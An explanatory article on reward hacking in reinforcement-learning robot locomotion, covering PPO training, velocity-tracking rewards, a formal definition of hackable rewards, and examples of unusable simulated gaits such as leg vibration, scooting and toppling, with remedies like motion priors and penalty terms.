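# Reward hacking in robot locomotion: why reinforcement learning finds unusable gaits, and how demonstrations steer it away

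## How robots learn to walk in simulation, and what makes a gait unusable

A legged robot walks by moving its joints in a repeating pattern while its feet make and break contact with the ground. Engineers long produced such patterns by solving approximate equations of the robot's motion for the motor commands. In reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes a reward, which is a numerical score for each moment of movement, and a training algorithm adjusts a controller by trial and error to increase its total score. This controller, called a policy, turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands and is usually a neural network. The method has produced robots that climb stairs and cross rough ground, but it also often produces ways of moving that score well in simulation and would fail on a real robot or damage it.

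Nearly all of this training happens in a simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a stable gait appears only after tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would take months of continuous running, wear out and break parts, and require someone to stand by to pick the robot up. A simulated robot can fall any number of times without damage. The drawback is that the policy learns only from the simulator's version of the motors and the ground.

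### From sensor readings to torque

The policy needs little information. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to control the four-legged robot ANYmal from the velocity of its body, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of each joint, the policy's own previous output, the commanded velocity and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain. The policy doesn't need the terrain measurements on flat ground.

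The output is a target angle for each joint. A second and much simpler piece of software, the PD controller (for "proportional-derivative"), turns these targets into torques, the turning forces that the motors apply:

torque = Kp × (target angle − current angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target in proportion to the distance left, as a spring would. The second resists motion, as a damper would. Suppose Kp is 40 newton-metres per radian and Kd is 2 newton-metre-seconds per radian. A knee at rest, 0.1 radians short of its target, receives 4 newton-metres of torque. If the knee is at the same angle but swinging towards the target at 2 radians per second, the damping term cancels this torque, so the motor applies none.

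In a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, described this arrangement as a damped virtual spring. The policy moves the far end of the spring about 50 times a second, while the PD controller recomputes the torque thousands of times a second. The leg therefore need not ever reach the target angle. The policy can place a foot's target below the floor to make the foot push, or move a target rapidly back and forth to make the joint shake. Morgenstein warns that when Kp, the spring's stiffness, is very high, almost any random target drives the motor to its torque limit in one direction or the other, which produces a jittery policy that often fails to converge.

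### The training loop

Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once on one graphics processor. In each round, every copy took 24 control steps, about half a second of movement, which gave a batch of 98,304 samples. The algorithm then updated the policy, discarded the batch and collected a new one with the improved policy. Training took 1,500 rounds and finished in under 20 minutes. It used about 147 million control steps, equal to about 34 days of walking for a single robot. A copy that fell onto its body restarted immediately, and the others restarted after 20 seconds.

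The algorithm raises the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode. Rudin and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward two seconds in the future counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). During training, the policy outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each joint, and the software draws the joint's target from that curve, so the robot keeps trying slight variations. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. An action's advantage, A, is the difference between the return it produced and the critic's estimate. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

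The difficulty is how far to go on the evidence of one batch. Write ρ for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then maximises the average, over the batch, of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is commonly 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, a further increase brings no gain in the objective, so the incentive for a violent change disappears. Taking the minimum keeps the clipping from hiding changes that make things worse. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any.

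PPO is old by the standards of the field, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the de facto standard for policies that have to run on real robots. The paper also reports two faster algorithms, which reuse old data instead of discarding it and trained a humanoid in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. None of these algorithms has a built-in concept of walking, so the reward has to define the task.

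### The task reward

The job is usually to follow a commanded velocity. The task reward is the part of the reward that scores the job itself, and Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, wrote it as follows for the A1, a small four-legged robot:

task reward = w_v × exp(−|commanded velocity − actual velocity|) + w_ω × exp(−|commanded yaw rate − actual yaw rate|)

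Velocity is forward and sideways motion in metres per second, and yaw rate is the speed of turning about the vertical axis in radians per second. Each exponential equals 1 when the error is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The weights w_v and w_ω set the relative importance of the two terms. Escontrela and colleagues list weights of 1.0 and 0.5 for the same terms in a longer hand-written reward. With those weights, the two terms add up to at most 1.5 per step.

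For example, a robot might be commanded to move straight ahead at 1 metre per second. If it moves at 0.9 metres per second without turning, the error is 0.1, the first term is exp(−0.1) = 0.905, and the total is 1.405. If it stands still, the error is 1, the first term is 0.368, and the total is 0.868, which is 58% of the maximum.

Rudin and colleagues squared the error and divided it by 0.25 before taking the exponential, which changes the two values of the velocity term to 0.961 and 0.018. Both forms are still in use. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses the squared form, and *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses the plain form, which leaves the error unsquared. The two differ most when the error is near zero. The squared curve is flat at the top, so a small error barely reduces the reward, whereas the plain curve has a sharp peak, so the reward keeps rising noticeably with even tiny improvements.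 Morgenstein advises against using the sharp form for every term, because the policy never settles at a low error and the robot jitters.

Neither form of the reward includes a term for leg motion, torque, foot contact, posture or energy. A policy that moves the body at the right speed by vibrating its legs against the floor can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare two rewards: the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what the designer actually wrote. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is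 hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then improves the written score but worsens the real outcome. If no two such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but the designer cannot assume so.

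The central theorem shows that when the policies under consideration include all those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small change in policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Such changes also exist among policies that already score well on the proxy, so considering only those policies does not make the proxy unhackable. Considering only a finite set of policies does guarantee that useful unhackable proxies exist.

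The proofs cover systems with finitely many states and actions, but a walking robot's joint angles are continuous, so the theorem serves here as a strong analogy. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* instead defines reward hacking by whether optimising the proxy leaves the true return below that of a given baseline policy. Still, given the theorem, we cannot assume that a short reward for a narrow job such as velocity tracking is safe merely because the job is narrow.

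### From the simulator to the machine

Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a physical robot. A policy that looks right in simulation can still fail at this step. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, observed that behaviours learned in simulation are often specific to the simulator. They varied the simulated physics during training so that the policy had to succeed under many slightly different conditions, and showed that a robot arm could then push an object to its goal without any training on the real system.

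Legged-robot researchers adopted the idea under the broader name of domain randomisation. Escontrela and colleagues randomly varied ground friction between 0.35 and 1.65, added or removed up to 1 kilogram of body mass, scaled the PD gains by up to 15% either way and abruptly changed the robot's velocity by up to 1.3 metres per second. Seo and colleagues also delayed the policy's commands and, on one of their two humanoids, shifted the centre of mass.

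Researchers disagree about how much variation to use in simulation. Morgenstein recommends less than most people use, and puts the effort into system identification, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match it. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, report reliable transfer on three main platforms and ten further robots without randomising the dynamic parameters. Seo and colleagues, however, found that randomisation made their humanoids steadier on hardware. In principle, varying the friction should eliminate a gait that works at only one value of friction, but it does nothing about an error that all the simulated copies share, such as a motor model that allows full torque at any speed.

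### Criteria for an undeployable gait

A gait is the repeating order in which the feet leave and strike the ground. In a trot, diagonal legs move together, and in a pace, legs on the same side do. An unusable gait scores well in simulation but would fail on the real robot, damage it or be unsafe. There are five reasons to call a gait unusable, and one can be enough.

A gait learned in simulation can be unusable because it demands more than the motors can deliver. A real motor has less torque available the faster it spins, because its rotation generates a voltage that opposes the supply. Many training set-ups leave out this effect and allow full torque up to a fixed top speed. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), a study of a one-legged robot that performs flips, found that without a realistic limit the policy relied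 on combinations of torque and speed that the hardware could not reach. The real robot may then push off with the wrong force and fail to complete the flip.

**Damaging impacts.** In early hardware tests, impact loads broke a sun gear, the central wheel of the gearbox, in the same one-legged robot. A simulated gearbox won't break on landing unless the simulator models that failure.

Some gaits are unusable because they depend on simulator errors. These errors are most likely when a foot touches the ground, since the contact is brief and the simulator advances in steps (5 milliseconds long in the work of Rudin and colleagues). A gait that gets its forward motion from how the software resolves a collision can't be reproduced in the real world. Escontrela and colleagues concluded that their policy trained on the task reward alone exploited inaccurate dynamics in this way. Its torques and motor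 speeds were also too high for the real robot, so they studied it only in simulation.

The usual measure of a gait's energy use is the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed. To calculate the power, Escontrela and colleagues multiply torque by joint speed for each motor and add up only the positive values. A robot that weighs 120 newtons and uses 120 watts to move at 1 metre per second has a cost of transport of 1. If it uses 600 watts, the figure is 5. Because the units cancel, the measure can be used to compare robots of different sizes. It leaves out electrical losses, such as the heat produced by a motor that holds a bent knee still and so does no mechanical work. Bjelonic and colleagues give a "full" cost of transport of 1.27 for ANYmal from a model that includes electrical losses, so their figure is not comparable with a purely mechanical one. Power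 consumption that is acceptable for a single jump may be too high for an hour's patrol.

An **unsafe or unstable posture** can make a gait unusable. The robot's trunk may scrape the floor, its knees may hit obstacles, or a light push may make it fall. Seo and colleagues end a training episode whenever any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground.

A gait that looks strange is not necessarily unusable. Morgenstein describes a humanoid that crossed gaps and climbed obstacles with many small stutter steps, which he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome", yet he rates the policy as very good. The gait was inelegant, but it worked on hardware. An example from Rudin and colleagues is less clear. Before they tuned the weights of their reward, the simulated ANYmal trotted reliably, but often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. A dragging leg may be more than ugly, depending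 on how it affects the foot, the motor and the robot's balance, and those effects can't be judged from a video of the simulation.

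## What the unusable gaits look like

Escontrela and colleagues measured one unusable gait and two usable ones on a simulated A1 robot following a commanded velocity. They trained one policy on the task reward alone and a second on the task reward plus 13 hand-written style terms, most of which penalise bad movement. They trained a third on the task reward plus a style reward from an adversarial motion prior (AMP), which scores how closely the robot's motion resembles demonstrations, in this case 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. Training the AMP policy took 4 billion control steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated movement, and ran in 16 hours on one graphics processor.

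Escontrela and colleagues then commanded four forward speeds in simulation and recorded the average speed and the mechanical cost of transport:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Measured speed, hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Measured speed, AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
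| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The paper is inconsistent about the hand-written reward: its text gives costs of up to 1.65, while the highest value it tabulates is 1.54.

The policy trained on the task reward alone moves the robot by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, and the feet hammer on the ground. The robot's average speed is still within 0.02 metres per second of the commanded speed at all four settings. The policy does about 13 times as much mechanical work per metre as the AMP policy at the slowest setting, and nearly five times as much at the fastest.

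The cost falls as the robot speeds up, which might look like an improvement, but the power does not fall. Multiplying the cost of transport by the speed gives the power per newton of weight. For a robot that weighs 120 newtons, the vibrating gait would take roughly 700 watts at the slowest setting and 1,000 watts at the fastest. The robot moves almost four times as fast for about 40% more power, which suggests that most of the power goes into the shaking and very little into travel. With the AMP policy, the same calculation gives about 46 watts at the slowest setting and 204 at the fastest, so its power rises roughly in step with its speed. (These are estimates, because they multiply two averages.)

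None of this affects the task reward. At a command of 1.2 metres per second, the velocity term, with a weight of 1, comes out as follows:

- task reward only: an error of 0.02, so exp(−0.02) = 0.98
- hand-written style terms: an error of 0.08, so exp(−0.08) = 0.92
- AMP: an error of 0.09, so exp(−0.09) = 0.91

The vibrating policy scores highest but uses about six times as much energy per metre as the AMP policy. These two policies make the task reward hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, at least for a designer who wants the robot to work on hardware.

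These rewards are calculated from average speeds, but training computes the reward at every step, so the true values could differ. For example, a robot that alternated between 1.0 and 1.4 metres per second would average 1.2 but receive only exp(−0.2) = 0.82 at each step. The hand-written and AMP rewards are also too close to rank, since the measured speed under the hand-written reward varied by 0.03 metres per second either way.

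As expected, the policy with no style reward usually tracks best, since its reward included nothing to balance against tracking. The AMP policy's reward weighted the task at 0.35 and style at 0.65. But accurate tracking does not require vibration. At 0.4 metres per second, the policy with hand-written style terms had the smallest error of the three and used about a ninth as much energy as the vibrating policy.

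Escontrela and colleagues never ran the vibrating gait on the real A1, so we can only infer that it would be unfit there. They also tested only one robot and one hand-written reward. That reward follows Rudin and colleagues, who describe a sum of nine terms, but the A1 version has 15, including the two for tracking. Other terms or weights might have closed the gap between a cost of transport of 1.4 and one of 1.0, but they would be much less likely to explain the gap between either figure and 14.

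Each AMP training episode began with the robot in a pose and motion drawn at random from the dog data, so the policy experienced good mid-stride states from the start of training, before it could reach them itself. The paper doesn't state whether the other two policies started the same way. If they didn't, some of the AMP policy's advantage may come from those starting states rather than the style reward.

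Vibration also appears in other experiments. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) describes a reward with a term for energy use. When the researchers removed that term, every training run converged to an unnatural and unstable gait, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after 4 seconds. They note that such high-frequency joint movements can burn out a real robot's motors. Penalising energy use removes the incentive to shake, but it doesn't guarantee an ordinary walk. In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021), an energy-minimising reward led a four-legged and a two-legged robot to take short, rapid steps on nearly straight legs.

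### Scooting and dragging

A simulated humanoid can also travel without using its feet. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected results in machine learning, describes a 2024 experiment by Batra and colleagues. The humanoid task usually restarts the trial when the torso drops below a set height, but Batra and colleagues removed this rule. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air, so that it seemed to glide across the floor.

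In this experiment, Batra and colleagues wanted as many different gaits as possible, whatever their initial scores on the walking task. They classified each gait by the proportion of time that each foot spent on the ground, so a value of 1 means the foot never leaves the ground. The scooting humanoid came close to 0 with both feet, although they had assumed that a walking robot couldn't reach 0 because it has to step on something.

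The experiment therefore shows that the simulated body can scoot and that the height rule normally hides this, but not that a reward for forward speed alone would make a humanoid scoot. Dharna and colleagues compare the scooting with a six-legged robot from 2015 that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. MAP-Elites, the search method used in that case, also collects many kinds of behaviour instead of pursuing a single best one. On hardware, either gait would put the robot's weight on parts not designed to carry it.

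*Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) reports a less extreme fault in a six-legged robot. Without the paper's extra reward, which draws on a gait learned earlier, the robot held its body low and kept four legs on the ground for long periods. The other two swung irregularly and barely touched down. The four legs therefore carried nearly all the load, though their long contact doesn't prove that the feet slid. With the extra reward, the robot used a regular diagonal gait.

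### Hopping, leaping and walking backwards

Much of the early evidence about strange gaits comes from a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator long used to compare learning algorithms. The standard task is to move as far and as fast as possible in one direction. *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) trained this humanoid with a method far simpler than PPO. The policy computed each motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings, without a neural network. The algorithm changed all the weights slightly in a random direction, ran the humanoid with that change and with its opposite, and moved the weights towards whichever scored higher.

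The method needed little compute, so the researchers could repeat the training with 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards, and others moved in a swirling motion. A reward for progress in one direction is the same whichever way the body faces and however many legs it uses. These gaits appeared with the seeds that led to slower training. Since the method shares so little with PPO, the gaits can't be attributed to PPO or to neural networks.

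Policies with high scores could also have unrealistic gaits. Researchers commonly counted the humanoid task as solved at a score of 6,000. Recht (2018), one of the three researchers, published videos of four gaits that reached this threshold and said that none looked particularly realistic. The best policy they found scored 11,600, but he called its gait "very goofy" and doubted that it would work in reality.

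The threshold is less demanding than it sounds because the standard reward includes a survival bonus of 5 points for every step in which the humanoid has not fallen. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore collects about 5,000 points. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. In *Teach Biped Robots to Walk via Gait Principles and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a two-legged robot trained with the default reward sometimes learned to stand still, because standing was stable and earned a reward for staying alive. This is reward hacking even though standing still would not harm a real robot.

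Recht also partly blames the simulator. To run fast, MuJoCo smooths out the abrupt change in forces when a foot meets the ground, and that change is a large part of what makes walking difficult. He does not show that the goofy gait depended on the smoothing. More direct evidence that learned policies can exploit the way MuJoCo models contact comes from a game of hide-and-seek, not from legged robots. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiding players in that 2020 experiment pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle until it passed through the wall and out of the other team's reach.

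The same reward can produce both good and bad gaits. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports training a humanoid on terrain with obstacles and gaps, using a reward mainly for forward velocity. The results varied considerably between seeds with identical settings. Some runs ended in "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits", but on each terrain several humanoids performed well and moved in a pleasing way, so a single good run is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

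A strange gait can also score lower on the task reward than a natural one. In *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (2020), a humanoid trained on the task reward alone learned a lopsided leap, with one leg always in front. Adding a reward for imitating human walking made the gait symmetrical and raised its task reward. With the A1, by contrast, the policy trained on the task alone had the smallest speed error at three of the four speeds. The humanoid's leap is a different kind of failure, because a gait with a higher task reward was available and training on that reward alone did not find it.

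### Toppling

Some programs imitate evolution to search for a way of moving. They copy candidate designs with random changes and breed from those with the highest fitness, a score that works like a reward. For a walking robot, an obvious measure is the distance it covers before it falls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from such work. In one, evolution produced tall creatures that gained speed by falling over. Other creatures fell and turned upside down instead of jumping.

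Toppling earns reward because the fall moves the body forwards. If a rigid column 2 metres tall falls over while its base stays in place, its centre of mass moves 1 metre forwards without a step. Gravity supplies the energy, and the taller the column, the further its centre of mass moves. A robot can topple only once per trial, so toppling is most rewarding when trials are short.

A robot can't grow taller to fall further, because its designer fixes its height. But a humanoid can still gain a little by falling forwards at the end of an episode, when a fall no longer reduces its future reward. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for a collection about surprising results. The stories show that such behaviour is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

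### A robot with no animal to copy

Most of these gaits look wrong partly because we know how a dog or a person moves. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a robot with no natural counterpart, based on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. The robot is about 25 centimetres tall, weighs just under a kilogram, and has four legs side by side that swing at the hip and change length. They first derived two gaits from equations of motion and ran both on the physical robot. One was a walk, and the other was a roll in which the legs spread out like the spokes of a wheel.

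They then used PPO in simulation to look for other gaits. Their reward function was more detailed than the bare task reward for the A1. It rewarded progress towards a target heading and staying upright, and penalized energy use, large actions and exceeding the joint limits. The robot learned a different walk from the derived one. Its outer legs did the stepping while its inner legs mostly hovered for balance. When the target was to one side of its starting direction, the robot kept one side of its body mostly upright and swung the other.

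Rolling was harder to produce. Sripada and Warrier added a reward for angular velocity, but without constraints on the joints, no weighting of the terms led to a proper roll. When the heading reward dominated, the robot learned a frog-like hop, twisting towards the target. When the angular-velocity reward dominated, it rocked in place, which earned the reward for rotation.

The rocking is a clear case of reward hacking, since the designers wanted the robot to roll forwards. The hop is harder to classify. Sripada and Warrier list it with the results of failed attempts at rolling, but they also count it among the novel gaits the search discovered. It moved the robot towards the target, so whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the forces it puts on the legs and motors.

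The robot learned to roll only after Sripada and Warrier locked the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, so that the legs already formed a wheel. The learned roll matched the derived one's speed of about 0.51 metres per second, but its cost of transport was higher, at 0.18 against 0.145. The robot rolled steadily on simulated ground that varied in height by up to 1 centimetre either way, but it succeeded only about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres and failed beyond that. Policies trained on uneven ground from the start consistently walked instead. Sripada and Warrier tested all the learned gaits only in simulation, so nobody yet knows whether the frog-like hop would work on the physical robot or break its legs.

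## Why training settles on these gaits

A velocity-tracking reward scores only the motion of the body, so a humanoid can earn the same task reward by moving its dozen or more joints in very different ways. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) makes this point about TOCABI, a full-sized humanoid whose many joints leave room for asymmetric and unstable gaits. Training still ends with one gait, and if the task reward barely separates the possible gaits, small side effects determine which one. These effects may have nothing to do with whether the gait would work on a real robot.

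### Side effects of the task reward

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) observe in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* that a policy rewarded for tracking a velocity tends to take many small steps, because they let it follow the command with the least body oscillation.

If a robot's speed swings by 0.2 metres per second either side of the command during each stride, the squared form of the velocity reward, exp(−error²/0.25), averages about 0.925. If shorter steps halve the swing, the average rises to 0.980. Shuffling adds an average of 0.055 to the reward per control step, and the robot keeps this gain unless another term penalises the extra footfalls, so designers often add a reward for the time each foot spends in the air. The humanoid reward in *AgentWorld* (2025), a simulation platform, still includes one to stop the robot from dragging its feet.

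Rudin and colleagues also blame velocity tracking for the trot that most learned controllers for four-legged robots used at the time, because a trotting robot can keep its body at a nearly constant speed. To test this, they gave a simulated ANYmal six seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away and based the task reward only on its distance from the target during the last second. Penalties on torque, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout. The robot's speed along the way no longer affected the task reward, so small steps lost their advantage.

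Without any reward for air time, ANYmal learned to take larger steps in an asymmetric, three-phase gait. Its policy needed less squared torque per metre than the velocity-tracking policy at low speeds, and about the same at high speeds. In simulation, it could also cross a 1.2-metre gap with 95% success, compared with 0.15 metres for the velocity-tracking policy. The researchers also ran their policies on the real robot.

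The new task had its own side effects. With the usual discount of 0.99 per step, a penalty five seconds away counts for only 8% of an immediate one, so the robot learned to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment. Rudin and colleagues countered this with a small penalty for standing still far from the target. They also had to make the final reward period long enough for the robot to stop in a stable pose. When the period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before the episode ended, which would make a real robot crash.

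### Forces that exist only in the simulator

The simulated ground can favour one gait over another as well. Most simulators check for contact only at the start of each time step, as Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, explain, so a foot can sink into the floor before the simulator responds. A foot that comes down at 2 metres per second travels 1 centimetre in a 5-millisecond step. Some simulators then push the foot out with a "soft" contact force:

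upward force = k_p × depth − k_d × min(vertical speed, 0)

The first term is a spring that pushes harder the deeper the foot has sunk. The second is a damper, which resists the foot on its way in because vertical speed is then negative. On the way out, the damper contributes nothing and the spring returns its stored energy to the leg. A hard floor returns far less. A gait with frequent impacts can get this push at each one, and no reward term penalizes it.

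Schwarke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground with several contact models. The robot hopped with soft contact, and with a more accurate "hard" model it placed its feet unreasonably and sometimes failed. A third model, which replaced the sudden onset of the hard contact force with a smooth curve, produced stable gaits.

The hopping suggests, but doesn't prove, that the spring supplied the energy for the hops. The training algorithm in these runs differentiated the physics equations to calculate how each action would change the outcome, so the contact model altered both the forces on the robot and the derivatives that guided its learning. PPO, which doesn't need those derivatives, found a stable gait with hard contact. The bad footholds therefore came from the search method, and the hopping may have too. *DiffSim2Real* (2024), a follow-up, reports that policies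 trained with the smoothed model also worked on a real robot, although they didn't yet match the best gaits from ordinary reinforcement learning.

On softer ground, training can produce a different gait. Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, trained policies for a four-legged robot on rigid ground and on a model of lunar soil, in which the force on the foot depends on the foot's depth, angle and direction of motion. The soil led to a qualitatively different gait that used more energy. This is a single-author study, done only in simulation.

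Real foot contact differs from simulated contact even on a laboratory floor. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), most simulators treat feet as rigid, while real robots usually have soft ones. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* notes that small inaccuracies in friction or contact stiffness can change a gait's forces and timing enough to destabilise it. A leg that vibrates against the ground, as in the A1 experiment, is subject to these errors many times a second.

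### A tracking reward that is flat at its peak

Even a deliberately added reward term can be too weak where it is needed. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026), a preprint by one unaffiliated author, analyses the squared velocity reward for a robot commanded to stand still. Its results come from one training seed and one simulated humanoid, which is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. The policy controls five joints in each leg and one in the waist. Bora trained it with PPO on a laptop, using 2,048 simulated copies of the robot.

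Let v be the speed at which the robot drifts, which is zero or more. The tracking reward is exp(−v²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the curve. Let g(v) stand for every other effect of drifting on the return. For instance, a robot may find it easier to balance while stepping slightly forward than while standing still. The total is

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v).

Bora's proposition is that if g has a positive slope at v = 0, standing still does not maximise f. To prove it, take the derivative:

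f′(v) = −(2v/σ²) × exp(−v²/σ²) + g′(v).

The first term contains the factor v, so it is zero at v = 0. This leaves f′(0) = g′(0), which is positive. The total therefore increases as v rises from zero, so some small drift scores better than none.

With σ = 0.5, a robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second still earns exp(−0.2²/0.5²) = exp(−0.16) = 0.85 of the maximum tracking reward. At 0.05 metres per second, it earns 0.99. In Bora's simulation, a policy trained with this reward crept forward whenever the command was zero.

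The proposition guarantees drift but doesn't give its speed. If g is linear, the drift settles at the speed where the slope of g equals the steepness of the tracking curve. A slope of 0.1 gives a drift of only about 0.013 metres per second, which few designers would mind. A drift of 0.2 metres per second requires a much larger side benefit, with a slope of about 1.36.

To fix this, Bora subtracts a penalty λ × |v| whenever the command is zero. The penalty has a sharp corner at zero instead of a flat top, so the slope of the total reward just above zero becomes g′(0) − λ. Standing still is therefore at least a local maximum if λ is larger than g′(0). With λ = 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Bora's penalty applies only while the robot should be standing, whereas the unsquared velocity reward has a sharp peak at every commanded speed.

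### Joints that no reward term covers

A joint's angle affects the return indirectly, for example through balance, even if no reward term includes that joint. If the return rises steadily as the joint turns in one direction, training keeps turning it that way until it reaches the end of its range, because nothing in the reward penalizes extreme angles.

This happened to the waist of Bora's humanoid. The original reward penalised waist movement, but that penalty came from the configuration of a robot that turns with its hips, so Bora removed it for training on rough terrain. The humanoid then held its waist at the 45-degree limit throughout every step. From the training log alone, this policy looked better than the corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of episodes against 5.3%. The two rewards contain different terms, so their totals aren't strictly comparable,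 but the twisted robot also fell less often. The twist may have helped it balance in simulation, but a real robot in that posture would press constantly against the joint's stop and couldn't turn its waist any further to that side.

A mild penalty is enough to keep a joint off its limit. If the reward subtracts μ × (angle − neutral angle)², the pull back towards neutral is 2μ times the joint's distance from neutral. The joint stays inside its range if the pull at the limit exceeds the slope of the side benefit. For example, with μ = 0.5 and a side benefit of 0.2 per radian, the joint settles 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, from neutral. *AgentWorld* penalises such deviations for the arms, hips and torso. Bora eventually gave the waist a commanded angle, as the body already had a commanded velocity, and rewarded the policy for matching that angle.

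### Stuck before the first step

In all these cases, the reward or the physics gives the unwanted motion a high return. But training can also stop at a gait with a lower return than another one the robot could perform. PPO and similar algorithms improve a policy through small changes. If every small change lowers the return, the policy is at a local optimum and stays there, even if a very different gait would have a much higher return. To start walking, a standing robot has to shift its weight, lift a foot, swing it and catch itself. Doing only one of these usually makes it fall.

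The bonus for staying upright affects how much reward a robot loses by falling this way. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, using ten random seeds for each experiment. They left the bonus out of the test scores to make the comparison fair. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step.

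This follows from their discount of 0.99, under which a robot that stays up indefinitely collects a discounted total of 100 times the bonus. A robot that falls therefore loses 100 points with a bonus of 1 and 500 points with a bonus of 5. Suppose a clumsy first step earns 2 extra points for forward progress. The step is worth attempting only if its chance of causing a fall is below 2% with the smaller bonus or 0.4% with the larger one, and few early attempts at walking are that safe. Standing still is not the best possible result under either bonus, because a robot that already walks well earns both the bonus and the reward for progress.

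The PD controller makes standing easier still, because one constant set of target angles can hold the robot upright. Reda and colleagues solved this problem for their walker without changing the reward. They started it from a much wider range of joint angles for the first 180,000 interactions, then returned to the usual near-upright start. For their other robots, they doubled the exploration noise, the random variation that training adds to the policy's commands. Both changes expose the robot to states that a motionless policy would never reach.

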